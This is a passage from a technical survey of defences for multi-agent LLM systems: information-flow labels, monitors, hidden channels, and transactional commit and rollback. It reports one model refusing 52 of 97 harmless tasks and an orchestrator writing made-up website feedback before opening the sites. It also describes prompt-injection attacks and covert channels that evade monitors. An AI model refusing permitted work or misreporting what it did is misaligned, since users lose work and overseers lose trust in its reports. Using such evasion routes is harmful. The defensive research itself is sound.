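The team also proved that no hierarchy of two or more agents is fully protected if one of its tools returns untrusted data. They assumed that a user can ask any agent to call any of its tools and use the result in a later call. If the agent with the untrusted tool has another agent below it, some request will make it paste the tool's result into an instruction. If it has only a parent, some request will make the parent call it twice and paste the first answer into the second instruction. The proof shows that such requests exist but not how often users make them.

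Protecting each agent separately stops some attacks. When the team rebuilt the OMNI-LEAK system with CaMeL agents, the attack failed in all five trials because it depended on a tool result taking over the database agent, which CaMeL prevents.

### Separate channels for instructions and data

The same paper's remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives each call between agents two arguments. `message` holds the instruction, which the receiving planner reads. `variables` holds data, and the planner sees only the names. In the support example, the orchestrator's program might contain:

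```
report = tracker_agent(message="Return the new issues.", variables={})
database_agent(
    message="Mark the customers affected by 'report' as notified.",
    variables={"report": report})
```

The database agent's program fetches the report with a tool called `get_variable` and can pass it to a quarantined model. The interpreter rejects a call if `message` depends on any tool output, and it preserves the origin and permitted readers of everything in `variables`. Answers returned to the parent need no new rule because CaMeL already treats them as tool results.

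The first rule excludes even trusted tool output. If Dana's name came from the customer database, the orchestrator can't put it into an instruction, however reliable the database is. In return, the plans stay protected even if a tool is mislabeled.

If we replace each call to an agent with the program that agent writes, the whole system becomes one large program that depends only on the user's request and other trusted information. Untrusted values can still cause the wrong customers to be marked, and, as with a single CaMeL agent, only tool policies can prevent this. The second rule makes such policies possible across agents, but the team ran every experiment without them.

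MultiAgentDojo, built to measure the effect, keeps AgentDojo's 97 user tasks but divides the tools in each environment among two to four agents under an orchestrator. The evaluation ran 949 attack cases for each model and configuration. The table gives percentages, and the completion rates have margins of error of roughly 5 to 10 points.

| Model | Tasks completed, no CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL | Attacks succeeding, no CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
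|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 69.1 | 53.6 | 52.6 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6 | 73.2 | 66.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4 | 38.1 | 24.7 | 36.1 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3 | 42.3 | 26.8 | 24.6 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8 | 13.4 | 7.2 | 2.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Moving from separate CaMeL agents to multi-CaMeL stopped about nine attacks out of 4,745. All nine had crossed from one agent to another in the way the paper describes, so the change stopped the kind of attack it was meant to stop. It also lowered task completion by about nine percentage points on average, which seems like a larger drop than the paper's word "modest" implies. GPT-5.5's completion rate was 21 points lower than without CaMeL, although no attack had succeeded against it without CaMeL. The team warns that this doesn't mean GPT-5.5 is immune, since attacks succeeded against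 every frontier model tested in a large public competition. Fable 5 scored low partly because it refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks. It completed 91.1% of the other 45 without CaMeL and 84.4% with either version.

On AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks, the average additional loss compared with separate CaMeL agents was 3.2 points. That average combines a 16-point loss for GPT-4.1 with a 6-point gain for Flash Lite.

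Most lost tasks failed because the planner had to commit to a program before seeing any data. In some AssetOpsBench runs, an agent couldn't find data for the requested machine or period, so it returned data for a similar one, and the parent's program continued with that data. The same problem can occur in tasks reported as completed. In one multi-CaMeL run of a Slack task that asks for feedback on two people's websites, the orchestrator wrote the feedback into its program before any agent opened the sites. It praised the "clean design" of a page that contained little more than an e-mail address and the planted instruction. The paper presents this run as having resisted the attack and completed the task.

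Multi-CaMeL covers only hierarchies in which each agent has one parent. Agents that message each other freely, share memory or keep their history between calls need further rules. The code also inherits a gap in CaMeL's interpreter that *The LLMbda Calculus* identified. If a program changes a value only when an untrusted condition holds, and the condition doesn't hold, the value keeps its trusted label even though it now reveals that the condition was false. Such a value could end up in `message`.

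### Labels in the metadata of tool calls

Multi-CaMeL requires every agent to run on the same interpreter. Companies that combine tools from several suppliers need a shared format instead, and Microsoft's *Information-flow control* proposes one based on MCP. Requests and results in MCP have a field called `_meta` for additional information. The agent's client puts labels there with each call, and the server returns labels with each result. A request to write to Dana might look like this:

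```
{ "name": "send_email",
  "arguments": { "to": "Dana", "body": "We are working on the fault." },
  "_meta": { "com.github.ifc/labels": {
    "$": { "integrity": "untrusted",
           "confidentiality": ["support", "billing"] },
    "$.arguments.body": { "integrity": "untrusted",
           "confidentiality": ["support", "billing", "Dana"] } } } }
```

The `$` entry labels the call as a whole. The second entry gives the body its own label, which can be less restrictive if the text came from a variable built only from Dana's record and the issue.

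Servers can use the same field to publish a policy for each tool, which returns allow, deny or ask. Microsoft's example for posting to a Teams channel follows the either-or rule from FIDES. If the context is untrusted, the policy fetches the channel's current members and allows the post only if all of them may read the content. If any of them may not, it asks the user and lists the people who would gain access. The policy fetches the list at call time, so the check includes members who joined recently.

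GitHub's MCP server can already return such labels. It marks content from public repositories as public and untrusted, and content from private ones as private and trusted. Trusting all content in private repositories carries the same risk as labeling the whole customer database trusted, since an employee may paste in a stranger's fault report. GitHub Copilot's command-line client has experimental support for these labels and enforces policies only for selected tools on that server.

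For servers that don't send labels, Microsoft offers a gateway that adds them. Somebody must write a labeling function for each tool and write or choose a policy. A fallback that takes less work is to use the hints that MCP tools can already include. A client could always allow read-only tools that have no contact with the outside world, allow read-only tools with outside contact only if every argument is public, and ask the user before any destructive call. It could also treat all results from the outside world as untrusted. But the server supplies these hints, so a malicious server could mark a tool that sends data out as read-only.

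Clients that don't recognise the labels can ignore them and keep working, which helps adoption but also means that labels can disappear without an error. If the orchestrator in a chain of agents runs on an older client, it will receive a labeled result and pass on the text without the label. An agent that other agents call through MCP could in principle receive and return labels like any other tool. Microsoft's post describes prototypes with a single agent and gives no measurements of security or utility.

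### Enforcing the rules at a gateway

*Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows* (Ntousakis, 2026), a master's thesis at Brown University, moves the whole mechanism into a gateway called SAMOS. All calls between clients and MCP servers pass through the gateway, so neither the model nor the planner has to change. SAMOS labels tools rather than data. A developer or administrator marks each tool's reading and writing as high or low confidentiality. The gateway keeps one confidentiality level for the session and updates it after every call.

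In the thesis's account of the GitHub attack, listing the public repository's issues marks the session as low, so the gateway refuses when the agent then requests a file from a private repository. This is an unusual confidentiality rule, since reading a secret does no harm until somebody sends it on. It works here because SAMOS has no label for trust, so "low" has to mean both "public" and "possibly written by an attacker". In the support example, the gateway would block the customer lookup itself, so the manager's legitimate task would fail along with the attack.

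Labels on tools also cause problems when one tool reads both public and private data. Ntousakis suggests either changing the tool to report the level of what it read, or splitting it in two, such as `get_public_file` and `get_private_file`. The first option requires suppliers to change their code, and the second relies on the planner to choose the right tool. The thesis assumes that the tools behave honestly, and its only test is the GitHub case.

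The paper leaves multi-agent systems to future work, and suggests that an agent in a confidential session could have a second agent fetch public information in a separate session. The second agent's answer would need a label. The gateway monitors only tool calls, so if the agents exchange text inside the client program, it won't record that the first session received anything.

### Rules about how records are derived

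A label combines everything that went into a result, so it can't express a rule about how the result was made. The head of support may be willing to publish the number of affected accounts, but not a count that covers only one customer. Data Flow Control, from DAPLab, a research group at Columbia University, states such rules directly. A policy names a source table, a destination table, a condition the output must satisfy, and what to do if it doesn't.

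DAPLab's main example is an agent that turns receipts into tax deductions. US law allows only half the cost of a meal to be deducted. Access control can't enforce this because the agent needs to read every receipt, and a check on the expenses table can't determine which kind of receipt a row came from. DAPLab's policy connects the receipts and expenses tables and removes any row that derives from a meal and claims more than 50%. A second policy rejects any expense that the agent inserts without reading a receipt, which stops it from inventing expenses.

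Tracking the origin of every record can slow a query down a hundredfold or more. Data Flow Control instead rewrites the query so that the database checks the condition while running it. In the group's example, a 100-millisecond query took 100.11 milliseconds with the check. The group also asked two frontier models to judge whether queries broke the meal rule, and they were right at most half the time. Each setting had only ten queries, five of which broke the rule, so always giving the same answer would have been right half the time.

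The agents don't need to cooperate or know about the rules, and the same policy applies to every agent whose queries go through the rewriter. But the policy currently applies only within a single query. If an agent first copies the receipts into an intermediate table, the policy doesn't follow them, and it has no effect once the database agent has put a result into a message. DAPLab lists both problems as its next research steps.

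### A graph of the whole workflow

*SafeFlow* (Dai, Ying and colleagues, 2026) keeps the labels in a central graph. Its nodes are tasks, messages, tool events and agent states, and its edges record which node came from which. The system is different from the protocol proposed in *SAFEFLOW* (Li, Zou and colleagues, 2025). The two papers share no authors, and the later one doesn't cite the earlier one.

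The graph uses seven labels. Two mark protected sources such as credentials, four mark dangerous actions such as sending data out, and one marks attempts to override the system's instructions. Labels follow the edges for delegation, messages, rewriting and summarising, so a paraphrase inherits the labels of its original. SafeFlow delays irreversible actions until it has checked the graph. For example, it blocks an outgoing e-mail if a credential lies upstream of it.

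A model reads the request and the events and assigns the labels, and fixed rules then apply. The model can't remove a label, but it can fail to assign one. When Dai and colleagues planted false authorisations in text that this model reads, the share of risky actions that kept their original source label fell from 98.3% to 93.8%, and attack success rose from 12.7% to 15.4%. An attacker can therefore influence the labels, although the effect was small in this test.

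Across 440 harmful cases from four benchmarks, SafeFlow reduced the attack success rate from 69.3% to 12.7%, while the completion rate for harmless tasks fell from about 95% to 91%. Attacks designed to hide or split the evidence succeeded against SafeFlow in 21% to 25% of cases. Multi-CaMeL's attack success rate of zero isn't comparable, because many of SafeFlow's cases begin with a harmful request from the user, which multi-CaMeL would trust.

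One experiment tested how much carrying labels between agents helps prevent attacks. When only three of the seven labels could cross from one node to another, and everything else stayed the same, attack success rose from 12.7% to 22.8%.

### What each design requires

| Design | Where the labels are | Who must cooperate | A tool without labels | Tested with several agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-CaMeL | With each value, in the interpreter | Every agent must run on the interpreter | Its output counts as data and can't enter an instruction | Yes, on two benchmarks |
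| Microsoft's MCP labels | In the metadata of calls and results | Client and server, or client and gateway | The gateway adds labels, or the client infers them from the tool's hints | No |
| SAMOS | On each tool, with one level per session | Clients must connect through the gateway | Somebody must annotate it by hand | No |
| Data Flow Control | No labels; policies name tables | Queries must go through the rewriter | Outside its scope | No |
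| SafeFlow (2026) | In a central graph | A trusted wrapper must report every event | The wrapper holds the call back or rejects it | Yes, on four benchmarks |

Multi-CaMeL has the clearest rule for messages between agents, but it has no way to get labels from an outside server. Microsoft's format provides one, so the two designs could complement each other, though nobody appears to have tested them together.

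### Channels that no monitor sees

All of these mechanisms depend on data moving through a channel that the monitor controls. Suppose the database agent saves a customer list to a shared drive with a shell command, and the mail agent opens the file an hour later. No message has passed between the agents, and the file has no label. Multi-CaMeL would still keep the file's text away from the mail agent's planner, because it treats anything a tool returns as data, but the record of who may read the list would be lost.

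Dai and colleagues report the same weakness in their graph. If a summary leaves out the link to a secret file, then to the checker the read and the message appear harmless and unconnected. Their wrapper holds back a dangerous action when it detects that the data's origin is missing, but it can't detect a channel that nobody connected to it.

Agents can also hide information in monitored channels, for example in the order of their messages or in file names. Dai and colleagues include a label for this in their larger label sets. Security engineers traditionally list such hidden channels and reduce how much information each can carry. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that this may not be enough as agents become more strategic and communicate in more complex ways.

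The more reliable remedy is to close the routes that the task doesn't need. Ntousakis has developers declare which networks, files and programs a tool uses, so that an administrator can run it in a container that blocks everything else. Zhou and Zhang treat such confinement as a precondition for mechanically checking that a system stays within its policy. But the shared drive has to stay open because the support staff and the agents both need it, so the file tool would have to store a label with each file and return that label whenever an agent opens the file.

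## How tool calls are staged, committed and undone

When a label check blocks a tool call, the effects of earlier calls remain in place, and an ordinary fault can have the same result. For example, if the database agent marks forty customers as notified and the mail server then goes down before sending any updates, all forty records are wrong.

Aborting a database transaction undoes all its changes, but agents' tools share no common undo operation. For example, restoring a file means writing back its old contents, while cancelling a technician's visit means calling a different function with the right booking number.

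Models are also slow. Databases often lock a record while a transaction uses it, which works well when transactions take milliseconds. But an agent reads a record, waits for the model to decide, and then writes. Locking the record separately for each call lets another agent change it while the model runs, and holding the lock throughout makes other agents wait. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) measured this with four agents working on two customer orders. Each call to a small model took about 700 milliseconds, and a lock on the whole workflow blocked every other agent for that time.

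Databases also usually hide unfinished changes from other transactions, but agents often share unfinished results. For example, the database agent may start using the tracker agent's summary before the tracker agent has finished. If the tracker agent's work then fails, the database agent has acted on a summary that is no longer valid.

### Running a call without making it final

Most agent frameworks treat an effect as final once the tool returns. Atomix, the runtime that Mohammadi and colleagues built, separates running a tool from making its effects final. Every call goes through an adapter, a short piece of code that identifies the resource the call touches, classifies its effect, and supplies a key for recognising duplicates. The adapter also supplies a compensation if one exists. A coordinating program, which is ordinary code rather than an agent, decides which calls belong to one transaction.

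Each transaction gets an epoch, a number that increases with every new transaction. While a transaction is open, Atomix records what the transaction reads and may change in a list called the footprint. Once all the transaction's calls have returned or been cancelled, the coordinating program seals the transaction, which fixes the footprint. If a tool then tries to add to the footprint, Atomix aborts the transaction. Without the seal, a tool could add a resource after Atomix had finished checking the others.

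The next check makes sure that no earlier work on the same resources is still under way. A sealed transaction T may commit only when

frontier(r) ≥ e(T) for every r in R(T)

where R(T) is the set of resources in the footprint and e(T) is the highest epoch recorded there. The coordinating program raises frontier(r) to a value e only after every transaction with an epoch below e that touches r has committed or aborted.

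Suppose transaction 5 has read Dana's record and is still waiting for its model's response when transaction 7 is ready to commit a change to the same record. The frontier for Dana's record can't rise above 5, so transaction 7 waits. A transaction that touches only Emil's record can go ahead. When transaction 5 finishes, Atomix compares version numbers. If transaction 5 changed the record after transaction 7 had read it, transaction 7 was planned from old data, so Atomix aborts it and schedules a retry.

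What happens to an effect before and after this decision depends on its kind:

| Kind of effect | When the agent makes the call | At commit | At abort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes that can wait in a private area, such as local file writes | Atomix stores the change and returns an acknowledgement | Atomix applies the change | Atomix discards it |
| Reversible or compensable changes, such as refundable bookings | The tool runs | Atomix accepts the effect as final | Atomix runs the compensation |
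| Irreversible actions, such as e-mails and bank transfers | Atomix holds the call and returns an acknowledgement | The tool runs | Atomix discards the call |

### A holiday booking

Mohammadi and colleagues illustrate these rules with an agent that reserves a flight, a hotel and a rental car and then e-mails a confirmation. The flight is refundable, the hotel charges a cancellation fee, and the e-mail is irreversible.

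The reservation calls run immediately, so the agent receives real confirmation numbers and can put them in the e-mail. When the agent tries to send the e-mail, Atomix holds the call and replies that the message is queued. The coordinating program then seals the transaction. If no earlier work on these reservations is outstanding, Atomix commits the transaction, which finalizes the reservations and sends the e-mail.

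If the flight step fails instead, Atomix cancels the other reservations in reverse order of dependency and discards the e-mail, so the customer never receives a confirmation for the cancelled trip. The hotel's fee is still owed, however, and Atomix reports such leftover effects as unresolved instead of recording a clean rollback.

The acknowledgement for a held call contains none of the information that the real call would have returned. This hardly matters for a confirmation e-mail, but it is a problem for a bank transfer if the agent's next call needs the transfer's reference number, which the bank hasn't issued yet. The developer would then have to commit the transfer in its own transaction and could no longer discard it.

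### Faults, conflicts and unwanted messages

The team ran three main experiments against simpler mechanisms that they implemented themselves in a common test program. In the fault-recovery experiment, GPT-4.1 handled customer requests from the retail part of τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, while the program made tool calls fail at random. Some calls failed before the tool acted, some failed afterwards, and some ran twice. A completed task counted as clean only if it left no duplicates or unwanted effects.

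Another experiment tested irreversible actions by sending messages to a real mail and webhook endpoint. The workflow then aborted for one of five reasons, such as a timeout or a stale read, with 100 trials per reason. Any message already sent by then counted as a leak. The table combines the results of both experiments.

| Mechanism | Clean completions, 10% of calls faulty | Clean completions, 30% of calls faulty | Messages leaked, of 500 |
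|---|---|---|---|
| Atomix | 73% | 57% | 0 |
| Restore a checkpoint and replay | 63% | 53% | 200 |
| Reserve first, then confirm or cancel | 40% | 3% | 0 |
| Compensation only | 37% | 7% | 400 |
| Lock, log and roll back | 33% | 3% | 0 |
| No transactions | 27% | 0% | 500 |

The lock-and-log mechanism imitates the transactional half of SAFEFLOW without its labels. All the mechanisms delivered every message that should have gone out.

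Atomix did not recover from faults significantly better than restoring a checkpoint. The two differed by three tasks out of 30 at the lower fault rate and one at the higher, and a larger run with 114 trials also found no significant gap. Restoring a checkpoint failed on messages, because the restored agent repeated calls that had already sent something. Atomix's lead over running without transactions shrank to 67% against 60% when faults came in bursts. The fault rates were meant to apply stress, not to estimate real conditions, so the 57% against 0% result shows a difference in mechanism more than a benefit that a company should expect.

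In the conflict experiment, several agents worked on the same retail order, some trying to cancel it and others to change its address. With four agents, locking each call separately allowed about five conflicting writes per run, the same as no protection. Atomix allowed none in 100 runs. Locking the whole workflow also prevented conflicts, but agents waited 112 milliseconds on average, and 45 milliseconds even when they worked on different orders. Optimistic checking, which lets agents proceed but rejects a write if the data has changed since they read it, also prevented conflicts and caused no waiting.

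Mohammadi and colleagues count rejected writes as overhead of optimistic checking and report none for Atomix, although Atomix also aborts and retries transactions with stale reads. Its waiting time isn't always zero either. In a test that used a real model and combined conflicts, faults and messages, it was 635 milliseconds per run, compared with 1,651 for the workflow lock.

In a version of that combined test with simulated pauses, 84% of Atomix's runs were clean at the lower fault rate, compared with 82% for optimistic checking, 81% for the workflow lock and 79% for reserving first. The four are statistically tied. The better argument for Atomix is that one mechanism covers all these problems with little work per tool. An adapter took about 17 lines of declarations, compared with roughly 50 for a set of reserve, confirm and cancel functions.

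Those few lines have to be right, however, because the runtime enforces whatever the developer declared. When the team deliberately named the resources too narrowly, 66 of 200 trials ended in conflicts. In the message experiment, marking the irreversible action as an ordinary one let 300 of the 500 messages out. Labeling a whole customer database as trusted creates a similar problem. The coordinating program must also be correct. When it raised a frontier too early, all 200 test transactions committed out of order.

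Even a correct setup can't make several irreversible actions succeed or fail together. If the forty customer updates belong to one transaction, Atomix still has to send them one at a time. If the mail server fails permanently after the twelfth, Atomix records which messages went out and stops, leaving twenty-eight customers without an update. To prevent this, the mail service itself would have to prepare all forty messages and release them together, which ordinary mail servers can't do.

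### Whether the result deserves to be committed

Atomix doesn't check whether the work in a transaction makes sense. In one test, it committed all 22 transactions that had invalid contents. With a validation check that runs just before commit, it committed none of them, but someone has to write that check for each kind of task.

Sun, Wang and Li (2026), in *Agentic Transaction*, make validity part of the definition. They define an agentic transaction as a finite series of steps

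τ = ⟨r₁, …, rₙ⟩, where rᵢ = (cᵢ, aᵢ, fᵢ)

At step i, cᵢ is the model's context, aᵢ is the tool or skill it uses, and fᵢ is the environment's feedback. The transaction commits only if it meets the task's conditions and preserves certain rules about the outcome. Otherwise the system undoes the transaction's effects or compensates for them.

From this they derive versions of the four classical database guarantees: atomicity, consistency, isolation and durability. Atomicity makes effects visible only after every required operation and check has succeeded. Consistency lets two runs take different steps as long as each committed result fits the task and the evidence. Isolation keeps concurrent agents from interfering with each other through prompts, memory and intermediate files as well as through data. Durability preserves the committed result together with its evidence, so that someone can reconstruct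 it after the model's context is gone.

The ACID-Agent system applies this approach to data analysis. It explores the data, runs code, and adds the step to its workspace only if the outcome passes validation. One validation signal compares the probability a small model assigns to parts of the code with and without the collected evidence in its context. If the evidence makes little difference, the agent probably didn't use it, so the system reruns the step, up to two times. Failed attempts are not saved to the workspace or the agent's memory.

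On KramaBench, a set of 104 data-analysis tasks, ACID-Agent scored 74.6% with the model Qwen3.5, while Claude Code scored 64.0% with the same model. With the stronger GLM-5.2, the scores were closer, at 77.4% and 74.2%, and ACID-Agent cost about five times as much per task. On the benchmark's environmental tasks, leaving failed attempts in the workspace and memory lowered the score from 90.0% to 78.3%. An abort should therefore also clear the agent's context, because otherwise the model keeps reading its failed work.

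The experiment covers a single agent whose effects stay in its own workspace, so it gives no evidence about e-mails, bookings or several agents acting at once. ACID-Agent also validates steps with a statistical estimate, so a wrong step can pass. That is acceptable for a draft analysis, but it makes the validation a weak basis for releasing a payment.

### Who chooses the compensating action

When a transaction fails after its bookings have gone through, cancelling them requires choosing the right calls and finding their arguments. A developer can't easily specify these in advance, because an agent decides the order of its actions as it goes.

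SagaLLM (Chang and Geng, 2025) leaves much of this to the model. According to *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026), a model turns the user's request into a plan, a person approves it, and a model converts the plan into code. The code pairs each operation with a compensation and keeps the compensations on a stack, so that after a failure, the most recent one runs first. Perera and colleagues object that the model can get the compensating operation, its inputs or the code wrong. An unexpected event during execution can also send the system back to planning, sometimes repeatedly.

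RAC keeps a log of every tool call outside the model. If a call fails, RAC retries it when the fault looks temporary, then asks a model for an alternative tool, and rolls back if neither works. To roll back, it rebuilds the order of actions from the log and compensates each action before the ones it depended on. For example, developers can declare that `cancel_flight` compensates `book_flight` and takes the confirmation number from the original result as its argument. A supplier can also put the pairing in the tool's MCP description, where any agent can find it. Afterwards, RAC adds a report of the failure and rollback to the agent's context so that the model doesn't, for example, charge a fee for a change that RAC has reversed.

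If nobody has declared a compensation, RAC prompts the model to find one. It did this in most of the paper's experiments, so the objection to SagaLLM's use of a model largely applies to RAC's results too. In those runs, RAC removes only the record of what happened and the order of the rollback from the model's control.

On five planning tasks that named the possible failures in advance, nearly every run succeeded, including those of an ordinary agent with no recovery mechanism. The systems differed mainly in the time and tokens they used. On one task, RAC took 15 seconds and about 10,000 tokens, while SagaLLM took 646 seconds and 250,000 tokens. Perera and colleagues then added three tasks with failures that weren't announced in advance and ran each three times. RAC succeeded in eight of nine runs and SagaLLM in four. The researchers couldn't get SagaLLM's published code to work and repaired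 it themselves, so these results may not fully reflect the original.

In the hardest task, an agent has to book flights for three people, but the third booking always fails, so it must cancel the other two. RAC managed this in two of three runs with Gemini 2.5 Flash but in none with GPT-5.4, a stronger model. The team attributes the drop to hallucination. With so few runs it may be chance, but it suggests that a log alone doesn't make recovery reliable while a model still chooses the compensating actions.

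RAC also treats a tool with no known compensation as though it had no side effects. This is correct for a lookup but wrong for a sent e-mail, which has no compensation either. If the e-mail confirmed a trip, RAC would roll back the other tool calls and leave the customer with a confirmation for a cancelled trip. Atomix avoids this by making the developer classify the e-mail tool as irreversible before any agent uses it.

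### Restoring the whole working environment

Coding agents mostly change files and programs on a machine that their operator controls, usually inside a sandbox (an isolated container or virtual machine). A system can save this entire environment and restore it later, without needing a compensating action for each command.

Files that the agent deleted stay deleted if only the conversation is restored. Restoring the files but not process memory causes a subtler fault, because a running program may still hold a file's newer contents in memory. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du et al., 2026) therefore saves files and process memory together as one consistent checkpoint. It takes the checkpoint between two actions, when no file is half-written.

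DeltaBox is fast because, on average, only about 12% of the process memory and 0.005% of the files change between steps. At a checkpoint, it freezes the current layer of file changes and puts an empty layer on top. Later changes go into the new layer, so DeltaBox can roll back files by switching to the old arrangement of layers. It also keeps a frozen copy of the process, which shares all unchanged memory pages with the running one, and restores memory by starting a new process from that copy.

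DeltaBox took 10.8 milliseconds to save a checkpoint, which it did while the agent was waiting for its model, and 1.9 milliseconds to restore one. E2B, a commercial sandbox that the team ran on its own server, took 1,072 milliseconds to save and 425 to restore. Restoring by copying the files and repeating every earlier command took 14 seconds. In searches where an agent tried many possible repairs to a program, saving and restoring took 1 to 2% of the running time with DeltaBox and 39 to 51% with the other systems.

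*Crab* (Wu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) saves time by skipping checkpoints that aren't needed for recovery. More than three quarters of agent turns, such as those that only read a file, change nothing that matters for recovery. Crab monitors each turn's effects on the operating system to determine how much to save. On command-line and code-repair tasks, recovery was correct in every case, compared with 8% of cases when a system restored only the conversation. Crab cut checkpoint data by up to 87%, and its running time stayed within 1.9% of that of a fault-free run. *Planarian* (2026) takes the same general approach and can restore only what is inside the agent's container.

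None of these systems can undo changes outside the local machine. DeltaBox leaves remote changes to other methods, such as transactions in the remote service, compensating actions, or delayed outputs. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) likewise finds that agents' checkpoint systems do not cover external state or lasting effects, however much of the machine they save.

A restore can even make an outside effect worse by causing the agent to repeat it. Suppose the mail agent sends Dana an update and its sandbox is then restored to a checkpoint from a minute earlier. The agent has no memory of the message, so it sends it again. Restoring a checkpoint leaked messages this way in the Atomix experiment. *Resume Means Resume* (2026) reports that Crab prevents such repeats by giving the restored agent saved responses for the calls it had already completed. The paper also describes ACRFence, a system that treats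 repeated actions as an attack, since someone who can trigger a restore could make an agent pay twice. ACRFence keeps a record of irreversible calls and checks it after a restore. Such a record has to be stored outside the state being restored so that it survives the rollback.

### When another agent has already acted

Suppose the tracker agent sends the database agent a list of forty affected customers. The database agent marks their records and tells the mail agent to prepare the updates. The tracker agent's transaction then aborts, perhaps because the issue changed while the tracker agent was reading it. If the system restores only the tracker agent, the database agent is still acting on a list that the tracker agent, in its restored state, has not sent.

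To make the system consistent again, the database agent must return to a point before it received the list, and the mail agent must return to a point before it heard from the database agent. This is called a cascading rollback. If A → B means that B acted on something A sent or wrote after A's checkpoint, then undoing A requires undoing every agent that can be reached from A by following the arrows.

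The cascade can also force agents back to earlier checkpoints. Suppose the database agent's last checkpoint was taken before it asked the tracker agent a question. Restoring that checkpoint also removes the question, so the tracker agent may have to roll back further than it originally needed to, which can undo still more messages. Distributed-systems researchers call this the domino effect, and systems limit it by coordinating when their parts take checkpoints.

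Compensations have to run in the reverse order of the messages. If the database agent booked a technician under a case that the tracker agent had opened, closing the case first might make the booking impossible to cancel. RAC's log gives this order for the tool calls it records. A text message between two agents creates the same dependency, but the recovery system can follow it only if somebody has logged the message.

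When Atomix runs a reversible change immediately, people outside the runtime can see it before commit, and rollback can't undo anything they have already done in response. For example, a support worker may have already acted on the marks. Atomix's checks protect only transactions that go through its adapters.

A system can prevent a cascade by holding each message until its sender commits. The database agent would then never see the list from the failed transaction, but every agent would have to wait for the one before it, which would remove much of the benefit of running them in parallel.

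A less strict rule, long established in distributed systems, lets agents act on each other's unfinished work as long as the system can still undo it. The system holds back only outputs to the outside world, until the state they depend on can no longer be rolled back. In the example, the database agent could prepare its marks in a private copy, and the mail agent could write its forty drafts straight away. The system would send the drafts only after the tracker agent and the database agent had both committed. If the tracker agent failed, the system would discard the copy and the unsent drafts.

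Applying this rule requires knowing which unfinished work each output depends on. Atomix can track these dependencies when agents communicate through a resource that its adapters record, such as a shared file. The reading agent's transaction can't commit until earlier transactions on that file have finished, and Atomix aborts it if the file has changed since the read. But when one agent puts text directly into another's context, no adapter records it unless the developer routes messages through one.

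*VST* (Li, Liu and Liu, 2026) puts the missing information in the message itself. Its agents search for signals that predict share returns, and every message between them records its sender and receiver, the transaction it belongs to, and whether that transaction is committed or speculative. The system can try several future rounds of work at once. It commits the whole result if it passes a series of checks, and otherwise returns to the exact state before the attempt. Li and colleagues note that the message records make the process auditable by design but that they haven't stress-tested it. The agents work inside one closed research system, so a rollback doesn't affect any customers.

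Holding output delays it, and the delay grows with the number of agents because a message must wait for the slowest transaction it depends on. If the tracker agent hangs, an Atomix frontier does not advance until the coordinating program stops waiting for the agent. The forty drafts could stay in the queue while the company's engineers repair the fault, and "We are working on it" would no longer be true by the time the system releases them.

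## What commit and rollback do to security labels

The forty drafts in the mail queue contain text from a public issue and from customer records, so they have security labels. The system has to check those labels before it sends the drafts. If it discards the drafts instead, it has to decide which other labels can return to their earlier values, because the agents that wrote the drafts have still read the issue.

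A system that combines labels with transactions needs five rules. Research on databases and agents supports the rules about commit, disclosure and aborts. The rules about staged and restored labels are deductions from how labels combine.

### Rule 1: staged labels stay inside the transaction

Suppose the database agent has read the tracker agent's summary and both customers' records, and then marks Dana's record as notified. The edited record gets the combined label of the old record and the agent's context:

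({support, billing, Dana}, trusted) ⊔ ({support, billing}, untrusted) = ({support, billing}, untrusted)

If this version became the official one, Dana could no longer read her own record, because an agent that had seen Emil's record wrote part of it. If each field had its own label, she would lose access only to the mark.

Staging puts the edit into a private copy. *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose et al., 2026) monitors an agent from outside its virtual machine and applies its file changes to a copy that only the agent can see. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong et al., 2026) also makes reversible changes in a separate copy, and it records which earlier results led to each change.

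The new label has to stay with the private copy. If the system relabeled the stored record immediately, a billing agent that opened it would become untrusted because of an edit that might never take effect. An abort would restore the record's label, but the billing agent's context would stay untrusted. An agent allowed to read uncommitted edits should read the private copy and take on its label.

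At commit, the value and its label have to change together. If the value changed first, another agent could briefly read attacker-influenced text labeled as trusted.

Authorised exceptions should follow the same rule. If a support worker endorses a new address for Dana during the transaction, agents outside the transaction shouldn't treat the address as trusted until after commit. If the transaction aborts, the endorsement should lapse, because a retry may produce a different address.

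### The three agents, step by step

The table follows the support example through one transaction. Every message carries its sender's label, and the system has a snapshot of each agent from before the transaction began. The agents share the transaction's private copies. The database agent also saves the customers' contact details in a file so the mail agent can open it.

In the table, "all" means everyone, S means support, B means billing, T means trusted and U means untrusted. A dash means the item doesn't exist.

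| Moment | Tracker context | Summary message | Database context | Staged copy of Dana's record | Staged list file | Request to mail agent | Mail context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the transaction | all, T | – | all, T | – | – | – | all, T |
| Tracker agent reads the issue | all, U | – | all, T | – | – | – | all, T |
| Database agent reads the summary | all, U | all, U | all, U | – | – | – | all, T |
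| Database agent reads both records | all, U | all, U | SB, U | – | – | – | all, T |
| Database agent writes the marks and the list | all, U | all, U | SB, U | SB, U | SB, U | – | all, T |
| Mail agent reads the request | all, U | all, U | SB, U | SB, U | SB, U | SB, U | SB, U |
| Mail agent reads the list file | all, U | all, U | SB, U | SB, U | SB, U | SB, U | SB, U |
| Monitor blocks the e-mail | all, U | all, U | SB, U | SB, U | SB, U | SB, U | SB, U |
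| Rollback of files only | all, U | all, U | SB, U | – | – | SB, U | SB, U |
| Rollback of files, restart of the mail agent | all, U | all, U | SB, U | – | – | SB, U | all, T |
| Rollback of files, restart of all three agents | all, T | – | all, T | – | – | – | all, T |

Dana's stored record keeps the label ({support, billing, Dana}, trusted) in every row because the transaction never commits. The staged copy of Emil's record has the same label as the staged copy of Dana's.

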